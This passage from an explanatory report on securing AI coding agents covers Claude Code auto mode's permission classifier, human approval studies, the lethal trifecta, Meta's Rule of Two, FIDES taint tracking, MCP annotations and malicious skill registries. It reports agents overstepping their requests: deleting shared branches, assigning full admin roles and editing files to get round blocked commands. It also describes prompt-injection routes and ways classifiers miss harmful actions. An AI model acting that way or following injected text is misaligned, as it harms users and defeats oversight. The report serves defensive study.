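Most developers probably get the most protection for their effort from the simpler measures. Operating-system limits around the whole harness cover local servers and hooks as well as the shell, with little slowdown. A virtual machine adds protection against kernel flaws, but neither of the leaks through approved domains involved the kernel. In Cowork's case, Anthropic reports that the virtual machine worked and its own custom proxy failed. A developer with a spare hour would likely gain more by shortening the lists of readable folders and allowed domains than by moving the same broad permissions into a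 stronger sandbox.

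## The case for checking each action when it is proposed

Even in the stricter sandbox, the release-notes agent could misuse the calendar access its task requires by deleting a real event or exposing project details to a stranger. A check on each action could block the deletion but still let the agent create a new event. Supporters want privileges to depend on what the agent is about to do and whether the user asked for it, regardless of which extension prompted the action.

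Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why the cause of a dangerous action may not matter, since blocking the action prevents the harm. The agent might be overeager, it might misjudge what the action will affect, hostile text might have misled it, or the model might be pursuing a goal of its own.

In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code repository), and the agent tried to delete the shared copies on the server. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. Ranking extensions by publisher would not have helped, because the agent was using ordinary tools for a legitimate user.

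### What written rules can settle

The simplest checks are written rules, such as the allow, ask and deny rules in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes it from the model's context, while one that names particular commands blocks only those commands. If the agent joins several commands together, an allow rule has to cover every part, but a deny rule blocks the whole command if it matches any part.

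Rules like these are predictable, but they match the form of a call, while many security requirements concern its content. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code in plain language. A classifier estimated that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and human labels suggested that the true share was lower. For example, a permission pattern cannot enforce "never commit secrets" because it does not inspect the file's contents.

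People may also write rules that leave most decisions for later. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set a rule for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

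The second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. It blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, while the group that decided case by case blocked 59.6%. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead under the rules. The categories were broad, so "ask" may have been a sensible choice, but it protected people only if they later refused the action.

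### How auto mode reviews a call

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to the permission classifier. According to Anthropic, the mode suspends broad allow rules, including those that allow every shell command, any use of an interpreter such as Python, a package manager's run commands, or starting other agents. The rules return when the user leaves auto mode. Users can turn on a setting that also suspends narrow shell rules.

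The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is tuned to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information and decides whether to block it. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. At that rate, a session with 250 harmless calls would have one false block on average. The agent can usually find another way to continue.

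Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, excluding simple lookups such as file reads. It withholds the agent's explanations because they might persuade the classifier that the user had implicitly agreed to an action. It also withholds tool results so that hostile text in a web page cannot influence the classifier directly. A separate scan looks for such text in tool results and adds a warning to the agent's context.

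Anthropic writes the classifier's rules in ordinary language, so they can cover conditions that a pattern cannot express. Hard-deny rules block an action whatever the user has asked for. Soft-deny rules block risky actions unless a listed exception applies or the user has explicitly requested that exact action. For example, a user can authorise the agent to overwrite a branch's shared history by naming that operation and the branch, but not by asking it to "clean up the repo".

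In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the assignment because the role went far beyond the request. A rule that allowed or denied all changes to access would have treated both levels of access the same way.

### What auto mode never approves, and when it stops

The built-in hard-deny rule blocks sending data such as code or secrets to an outside destination. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that someone who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard-deny rules, but replacing the list without keeping its default entry removes the built-in rule.

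By default, Claude Code's classifier cannot approve the deletion of critical folders, such as the user's home folder. In a terminal, Claude Code asks the user and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. The check misses some commands that could delete these folders.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user. These limits prevent an agent from continuing to try variations until the classifier makes a mistake. If the user approves the action, auto mode restarts. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with its other work.

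### How closely people read permission prompts

The case for replacing the user's approval depends on how carefully users would review the same actions. Anthropic's August article reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts out of habit. The two figures are not directly comparable, since most prompts are probably for safe commands and a user may reject a plan just because it is a poor way to do the job.

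The settings people choose are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for the shell. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters, which permits nearly as much. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Anthropic also found that 62% had used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks. Many users had therefore stopped relying on approval prompts before auto mode became the default.

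Developers describe themselves as somewhat more careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

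Even an attentive user may not be able to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear, as when it showed the name of a setup script but not its code. Some reports involved both problems.

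### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic also commissioned a controlled study, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

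The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. A person reviewing everything the classifier allows would therefore stop very few additional commands if they were no more attentive than these testers.

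The testers also did worse as sessions grew longer, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

The study probably understates how well developers protect their own work, because the testers had no files of their own to lose. It also used one obviously dangerous command per session, so it provides little evidence about subtler mistakes. In Yan's independently funded study, people who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. But each person made only 18 decisions, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Human review may work much better when prompts are few and clear, but the two studies' rates cannot be compared directly because the people and actions they tested were so different.

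### Flagged sessions in real use

Anthropic analysed real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on.

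Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action at that severity level or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This supports the tester study, but auto mode may not have caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often Claude Code causes serious harm overall.

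### How often the classifier misses

Anthropic's earlier engineering article reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That is about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change without agreeing to let it overwrite the branch's history.

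Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. After Anthropic improved it, the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of these attacks came from a set Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement was not limited to known examples. But the new version missed about 2% of the attacks in that set that the old one had caught.

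The classifier did much worse when the limits of the user's request were unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on tasks where the goal was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. The system missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions, partly because 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

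Anthropic exempts project edits from auto mode's classifier because developers can usually inspect and undo them through version control. Ji and colleagues found that when the expected command was unavailable, agents sometimes edited a file to get the same result. A check on shell commands can therefore miss a harmful change that the agent makes another way. Anthropic has changed auto mode since April, but most edits in the working folder still skip the classifier.

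In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands it allowed in the tester study and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, including a prompt-injection evaluation it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. He also doubts that any version could protect against a malicious third-party package that a project's instructions present as a normal part of testing. The install command might look routine and fit the user's request, but the danger is in code the classifier has not examined.

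### Where a person should still approve

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. Missing one harmful action in 15 may be acceptable for edits the developer can undo, but it would be hard to accept for commands that could delete a company's customer records.

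A person may also know things the classifier does not, for example that last night's backup failed or that a colleague is using the same database. Salerno and colleagues found that 76.6% of survey respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. This suggests that people try to save their attention for serious decisions, although the survey did not measure whether their decisions were better.

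More prompts can make this harder. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and concludes that sending that reviewer more actions can make the system less safe. The result was not tested on people, but it fits the decline in Anthropic's tester study. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some entirely. Claude Code users can do this by keeping auto mode on and writing ask rules for the few operations they want to approve themselves.

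A prompt also has to help the person refuse. In another part of Yan's study, a model reviewed the 18 actions first and referred ten to participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. For irreversible actions, a prompt should at least state what will change and whether the user mentioned that change in their request.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* also recommends confirming the goal and scope before work starts. Users often object at this stage, rejecting 39% of plans. An approved plan could also give the classifier clearer evidence of what the user wanted, evidence that was missing in many of the cases it got wrong.

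### Why the check still needs provenance

The classifier does not check what a local MCP server or a plugin's hook does in its own code, so someone still has to decide which programs to install and how to confine them. A harness could treat all extensions alike if the classifier checked every action and classified it correctly.

The classifier also uses provenance for the calls it reviews. A request from the user counts as authorisation, but text from a tool result does not. The classifier trusts remote repositories configured when the session started, but not any added later. It ignores auto-mode settings stored in a project's files, because the author of a downloaded project could otherwise add exceptions to the rules.

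The classifier often cannot determine where the details of a call came from. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent proposes cancelling job abc123, the classifier cannot check whether a database returned that ID or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because showing the classifier the database's output would also expose it to any hostile text in that output.

Information missing from the operation itself can determine whether it should be permitted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) describes a benchmark that keeps the requested operation and the policy the same but changes the evidence of authorisation. The operation is permitted in some versions and forbidden in others, so a check based only on the operation must get some wrong.

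Developers consider both the action and its source when deciding whether to approve a request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task, and 57.0% were more likely to approve one if they trusted the tool or its vendor.

A harness could give the classifier this information without the hostile text. Claude Code already lets a hook attach a note to a tool result, which the classifier reads as context from the application. An organisation could use such a note to record that a calendar entry came from someone outside the company. The note could also record the extension's trust tier. The classifier would then require clearer evidence of the user's intent before allowing a risky call prompted by an unknown publisher's extension, but a high tier would not be enough to approve a call.

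### The release-notes example under an action check

Auto mode's default rules cover both problems that remained in the strict sandbox. One rule blocks the agent from deleting anything that it did not create and the user did not name, so the classifier should stop it from deleting a real event. Another blocks sharing sensitive details with people the user has not authorised. But if the agent adds project details to the stranger's existing event, the call may identify the event only by its ID. The classifier would not have seen the calendar's response, so it might not know who can read the event.

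The check is weaker for the built-in file editor. If the developer has allowed all reads outside the project, the agent can open the password file and copy its contents into the release notes without the classifier checking either action. The classifier could still stop the leak if the agent tried to commit or upload the notes, but not if the developer published them by hand without noticing the passwords.

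The release-notes skill could have the opposite problem. Suppose the developer wrote a step into it that posts finished notes to an outside website. The current request is only for a draft and a calendar entry, so the classifier may block the post even though the developer wanted it. Telling the classifier that the developer wrote the skill would help, as would a clearer request.

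## The case for limiting combinations of tools in a session

Auto mode's classifier does not receive what the calendar server returned, so it evaluates a shell command in much the same way before and after the agent reads a stranger's invitation. Supporters of session limits think reading the invitation should change what the agent can do next. They also consider how tools combine. An email search tool can do little harm if the agent can only answer its user, but if the agent can also write to strangers, it can leak what the search finds. On this view, a harness should assign privileges to the whole session, based on what the model has read so far and what its tools can do together.

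### Three ingredients of data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. The attack needs all three because it works by using the attacker's text to make the agent send out private data.

The ability to send data out is probably the hardest of the three ingredients to remove. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click. The other two, private data and untrusted content, often come together, since an email reader holds private messages and lets any stranger write to the model. A few extensions are dangerous on their own. GitHub's MCP server combined all three ingredients through public issues that anyone can file, access to private repositories, and pull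 requests that could expose the contents of those repositories.

More often, the user puts the combination together. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol describe a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. They consider the code tool the crucial part, and it would have been just as dangerous if it had come with the harness. They conclude that risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". Someone reviewing the calendar server beforehand could not have known which other tools would run alongside it.

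According to Willison, vendors usually fixed such leaks in their own products by blocking the route by which data left, but they cannot do that when users combine tools themselves. He advises those users to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this advice into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

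- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or another reliable check has to validate them. Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it includes changes such as deleting a file, so the rule also covers sabotage.

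Meta's main example is an email assistant that an attacker tries to hijack with a spam message. Its developers could remove A by letting it read only mail from trusted senders. They could remove B by running it in a test environment without real data, or restrict C by requiring approval for each draft to an unfamiliar recipient. An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

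A coding agent with an unconfined shell can open private files and reach the network from the start of a session. Once it reads an untrusted web page, it has all three elements of the combination that the rule limits. The rule therefore leaves such an agent little freedom unless a sandbox or a narrower set of tools first removes one of the three.

A session with only two of the properties can still cause some harm, such as false release notes. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover misinformation or an agent's own mistakes, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

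### What a tool declares about itself

To apply such a rule, a harness has to know which tools supply which ingredient. MCP servers can describe their tools through annotations, which the protocol added in March 2025. Model Context Protocol's maintainers list four that concern behaviour:

| Annotation | What it indicates | Assumed if missing | What a harness could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
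| `destructiveHint` | Its changes can destroy something, not just add to it | True | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | True | Examine its output for untrusted text |

The defaults treat a tool with no annotations as the riskiest kind. This is cautious, but many servers provide no annotations, and harnesses vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

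A server can also falsely mark a tool as read-only when the tool deletes the user's files. During review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification instead defines every annotation as a hint, which clients are to distrust unless they trust the server. Each client decides how much weight to give the hint.

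A harness could sensibly accept an unknown server's label when it marks a tool as destructive, since that only adds an extra prompt, but not when it marks a tool as harmless, since that would remove a protection.

The maintainers distinguish a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which is enforced. If safety depends on a statement being true, they want the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime to enforce it. For instance, a network rule should enforce a promise that a tool never sends data out.

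Even accurate annotations would not cover all of Willison's test. None of the four indicates whether a tool reads private data, and `openWorldHint` does not distinguish tools that read outside text from tools that send data out. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a possible `egressHint` that would make this distinction by marking tools that can send data out.

### The trust and sensitivity proposal

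SEP-1913, a formal proposal to change the Model Context Protocol, would label the data that tools return. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it. Morrow's summary in the discussion of *SEP-1862* lists labels for sensitive data, private data, outside sources and suspected malicious activity, along with a record of where the data came from. A server could label each search result separately, since a single search might return both a colleague's document and a stranger's.

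The labels would accumulate during a session. The sensitivity level could rise but never fall, a yes-or-no warning would stay on once any result had set it, and the list of sources would grow. For example, reading ten public files after a highly sensitive one would not lower the session's sensitivity level.

SEP-1913 has not been accepted and looks unlikely to make the next release of the Model Context Protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed it as a draft in April 2026, and the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, with entries up to October, does not include it. The interest group discussing it can only make recommendations, and an older proposal like this one needs a working group or the core maintainers to sponsor it before its next formal review. Under the protocol's November roadmap, the next release is due on 30 March 2027 and the review window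 closes two and a half months earlier. The roadmap's annotation work concerns the intended audience and priority of content, and none of the five priority areas in Model Context Protocol (2026)'s August announcement covers trust labels.

Acceptance would give harnesses a shared vocabulary, but the server would still write the labels. The harness would also have to keep the session's running total, because the July 2026 specification removed sessions from the protocol.

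### How FIDES carries labels forward

Harness makers can act without waiting for the protocol. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft agent design that uses taint tracking, which attaches labels to data and passes them on to everything derived from that data.

FIDES gives each item two labels. One records whether the item is trusted or untrusted. The other records how confidential it is, for example by listing the people who may read it. If the agent combines two items with permitted readers S₁ and S₂, the people who may read the result are

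S₁ ∩ S₂

and the result is untrusted if either item was. Since nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, the basic method assumes that all of them did. Once the model reads something untrusted, the session is tainted, and every later tool call inherits the label.

Before each call, ordinary code applies two policies. A consequential action, such as a bank transfer, requires a trusted call with trusted arguments. For a message to recipients R, containing data that S may read, the policy requires

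R ⊆ S

so everyone who receives the data must already have the right to see it. This second policy cannot stop hostile text from prompting a message, but it limits what the message can reveal.

Limiting combinations of tools also catches leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who asks about the figures but isn't entitled to see them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. Once the agent has read both, only Alex may read what it writes, so it needs approval to reply to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the agent could reply without approval.

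If applied this strictly, the policies would stop an agent from doing much after it reads its first email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results from the main model by storing them in variables, and has a separate model without tools read them, as CaMeL does. It can restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no. A single yes or no is very unlikely to carry an attack, so a policy can let the main model read it and still act. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES chooses its steps as results arrive.

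### What the policies stopped, and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested these designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the number of successful attacks, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misclassified, and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
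| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables prevented most attacks even without the policies, and the policies stopped the rest. But stopping every attack depended on accurate labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas somebody labelling a real inbox would not know in advance where the hostile text would be.

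Averaged across the four settings, task completion fell from about 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES with policies and about 42% for taint tracking without variables. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES led that simpler design by 16 points instead of 8, mainly because o1 handled the variables better. Both models are old as of late 2026, so current ones would probably show a smaller drop in task completion.

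Better models cannot recover all of the loss, because some of the blocked tasks cannot be completed without breaking the policies. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES treats the file as untrusted, so it blocks the payment the user wanted.

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that a developer can set FIDES to block a forbidden call or ask a person whether to allow it. FIDES treats a tool without labels as trusted and public, the opposite of MCP's cautious defaults. If a developer forgets to label an email tool, a stranger's message can enter the session without FIDES marking the session as untrusted.

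Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental labels to GitHub's MCP server and Copilot's command-line agent. In the version Microsoft describes, the agent enforces policies only for selected tools from that server. For other servers, Microsoft offers a gateway, but someone has to configure each tool. Microsoft also suggests inferring the rules from tool annotations, for example by allowing a read-only tool that contacts external systems only if all its arguments are public. That would take much less work, but the protection would again depend on the annotations being true.

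### What the invitation does to the shell

Suppose the developer's harness applies both FIDES policies to the release-notes task, treats shell commands and file edits as consequential, and labels outsiders' calendar entries as untrusted. The project's history is trusted, and only the team may read it.

| After this step | Session label | Built-in shell |
|---|---|---|
| The developer types the request | Trusted, public | Available |
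| The agent reads the project's history | Trusted, readable by the team | Available, but cannot send the history to outsiders |
| The agent reads the stranger's invitation | Untrusted, readable only by the developer | Blocked, or needs approval |

The shell loses its privileges because of something that arrived through the calendar server, even though neither the program nor its publisher has changed.

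The file editor might still open the password file. In Microsoft's example, a tainted agent can read a file of secrets because the framework blocks the leak at a later step. Here the harness would label the passwords as private and stop the agent from sending them to anyone else. It would also stop the agent from writing them into the release notes, which the basic sandbox allowed.

Unfortunately, it would also refuse to create the calendar event. The order of the work determines what it refuses. If the agent writes the notes before it opens the calendar, only the event is blocked. But if the agent starts by reading a public project's history through GitHub's labelled server, the session is tainted from the first step, because that server marks everything from public repositories as untrusted.

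The agent could keep the invitation hidden in a variable and ask the model that has no tools whether a particular day is free. It could then create the event based on the yes-or-no answer. As with CaMeL, the invitation could make that answer wrong but could not control the shell.

All this assumes that the calendar server is honest. Costa and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted, so tool poisoning falls outside their guarantees.

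### Tasks that need all three ingredients

Willison's advice to avoid the combination rules out much of what people want from agents. An email assistant, for example, has to read strangers' messages, have access to its user's private information and send replies. In about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, but only 5% of its office tasks, the right next step depends on what the agent reads. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses, such as background jobs with nobody available to approve actions, will not fit its rule easily.

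One reply is to ask for a person's approval only when a session combines the risky capabilities. The email assistant could read and draft freely, then ask before sending. Such a prompt can also be more informative than a request to run a command. Microsoft suggests showing where the untrusted text came from, or who would see the data for the first time. That might reduce habitual approval, but Meta warns that users may confirm these prompts blindly, and neither company reports testing whether people answer them more carefully. The prompts may also become frequent, because when a long session is tainted in its first minute, every later consequential action needs approval.

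Splitting the work between sessions avoids some of those prompts. One session could read the calendar without access to the project and return a free date. Another could use the shell and the project's files without access to the invitation. The handover has to be limited to something like a date in a fixed format, which leaves very little room for instructions. A written summary could carry the stranger's instructions across, as happened when Peters-Gill and colleagues' agents passed summaries to one another.

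Files can also reconnect the sessions. If the first session saves its notes and the second loads them, the file has to keep its untrusted label. Costa and colleagues' model labels the data that tools write as well as the data they return to the agent. If a harness discards its labels when a session closes, it could treat the same stranger's text as trusted in the next one.

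## Does the publisher or a review predict that an extension is safe?

Labels like those in FIDES help only if somebody has correctly decided which sources to trust. Trust tiers depend on a similar decision about whole extensions. By late 2026 researchers had enough data on skills to check how well a publisher's identity or a review predicts safety, although much of that data came from companies that sell security products. There is much less data on MCP servers.

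### How many skills are malicious

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful count of malicious skills. The researchers collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community registries that list public GitHub projects without vetting them. They used pattern-matching rules, along with a model that read the written instructions, to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills. They ran each of these in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls. In this test, 762 skills showed a warning sign, such as a connection to an undocumented address. Two researchers independently examined all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the full collection.

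Of the 157 malicious skills, 110 fetched and ran outside code, usually to collect credentials, without trying to override the agent's instructions. Another 16 tried to override those instructions but fetched no outside code, and eight did both. Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the individual faults in the skills' main instruction files, so a scanner that examined only scripts would have missed most of them. The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

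The 0.16% figure is a lower bound because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and the researchers never ran the skills that matched no pattern. They also rechecked 413 of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed, and found missed attacks in 1.9% and triggers that had not fired during the test in 93.2%. If all such triggers were malicious, the true rate would be about 4%, but Liu and colleagues do not show that they are.

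Most other counts are also well below 1%. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé scanned about 134,000 skills on three marketplaces and manually reviewed those their detector flagged. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, published the ClawHub registry's verdicts on 67,453 skills, but did not intend the data as an estimate of prevalence. Snyk, which sells security products, reports a higher rate in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, based on a much smaller sample from early 2026.

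| Source | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Behaviour in a container, then two reviewers |
| Etteib and colleagues | About 134,000 | 131 | 0.10% | Automated detector, then human review |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% | The registry's own verdict |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Payloads that Snyk confirmed |

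Much larger percentages usually measure security problems in general, which can include careless work by honest authors. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) flagged 26.1% of skills for possible vulnerabilities, and Snyk found at least one critical issue in 13.4%.

VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills by early February (VirusTotal, 2026). Its October article, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), draws on 35,878 submitted skills. This large collection cannot show how common malicious skills are, because submitted skills are not a random sample of what people install. The article concerns instructions that human reviewers do not notice. Liu and colleagues had also found instructions hidden in places such as comments or invisible characters, which made up 16 of the 632 faults they labelled. Somebody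 who reads only the formatted page could approve such a skill in good faith.

### Mass publication on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, and ClawHub is its public registry. Koi Security, a security company, began auditing ClawHub in late January and disclosed a coordinated campaign of malicious skills on 1 February. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, and one account had published 677. The skills installed programs that stole API keys, saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data from Macs and Windows computers.

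Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. No marketplace tied accounts to verified identities, so nobody could have distinguished the twelve from honest newcomers in advance. The attackers also gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the malicious skills made up about 20% of the registry at the time. A low average across many registries can therefore hide a high risk in one registry at a particular time.

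The problem continued after February. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a November report from Acronis, which also sells security products.

Liu and colleagues found a similar concentration elsewhere, with one publisher responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills in their study. Each of the 85 imitated a different brand, and all were built from the same template. Identifying such a publisher can make it possible to remove a large share of the known malicious skills at once. But the publisher can presumably return under another name, so a record of bad behaviour is more useful to a harness than the lack of one.

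*Agent Skills in the Wild* compared the 15 most prolific publishers in its sample by the share of their skills that its scanner flagged, though a flag is not a confirmed attack. For 13 of them, the share was between 16.9% and 34.2%, not far from the average of 26.1%. The other two had rates of 55.8% and 72.0%, and the account with 55.8% was 68 days old. An unusually bad record may therefore justify a closer look, but publishing many skills is not a sign of quality.

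Popularity is no better a guide than the publisher's identity. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested whether seven simple features of ClawHub skills, including downloads, stars and the number of versions, predicted which skills would still be listed at a later date. None did so consistently, and the association with downloads changed direction between samples. Remaining listed is a weak measure of safety, since about 98% of the skills listed in June were still there in July, but the result gives a harness no reason to trust a skill because many people have downloaded it. User feedback is also scarce. Of the 65,175 skills listed in June, 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment, although nearly all named an owner.

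### Extensions that turned hostile after gaining users

An attacker can also publish a useful extension, wait for people to install it and then change it. In September 2025, a new version of postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, began secretly copying its users' messages to an outside address. Earlier versions had worked normally, so a review of them would have found nothing wrong.

Attackers later used the same approach with skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. Zenity Labs, the research group of another security vendor, found dozens of variants, and one family had 1.7 million downloads. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims because they can include automated downloads and attackers can inflate them.

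Such a skill could have moved up a tier in Jiang and colleagues' system before the attackers changed it. Pinning would have kept existing users on the harmless version until somebody reviewed the update.

That review is easier if the reviewer sees only what changed. Liu and colleagues found a malicious copy of a legitimate presentation skill that differed from the original by three lines out of 487. The added lines made the agent run a script that uploaded the user's files. A reviewer reading the whole copy could easily have taken them for an ordinary backup step, but would have spotted them immediately by comparing the two versions.

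### A test skill that passed review

Pinning and repeated review both examine the skill's own files, so they don't cover important instructions kept elsewhere. AIR, a company that sells a plugin marketplace and a security filter, demonstrated this limitation in June 2026.

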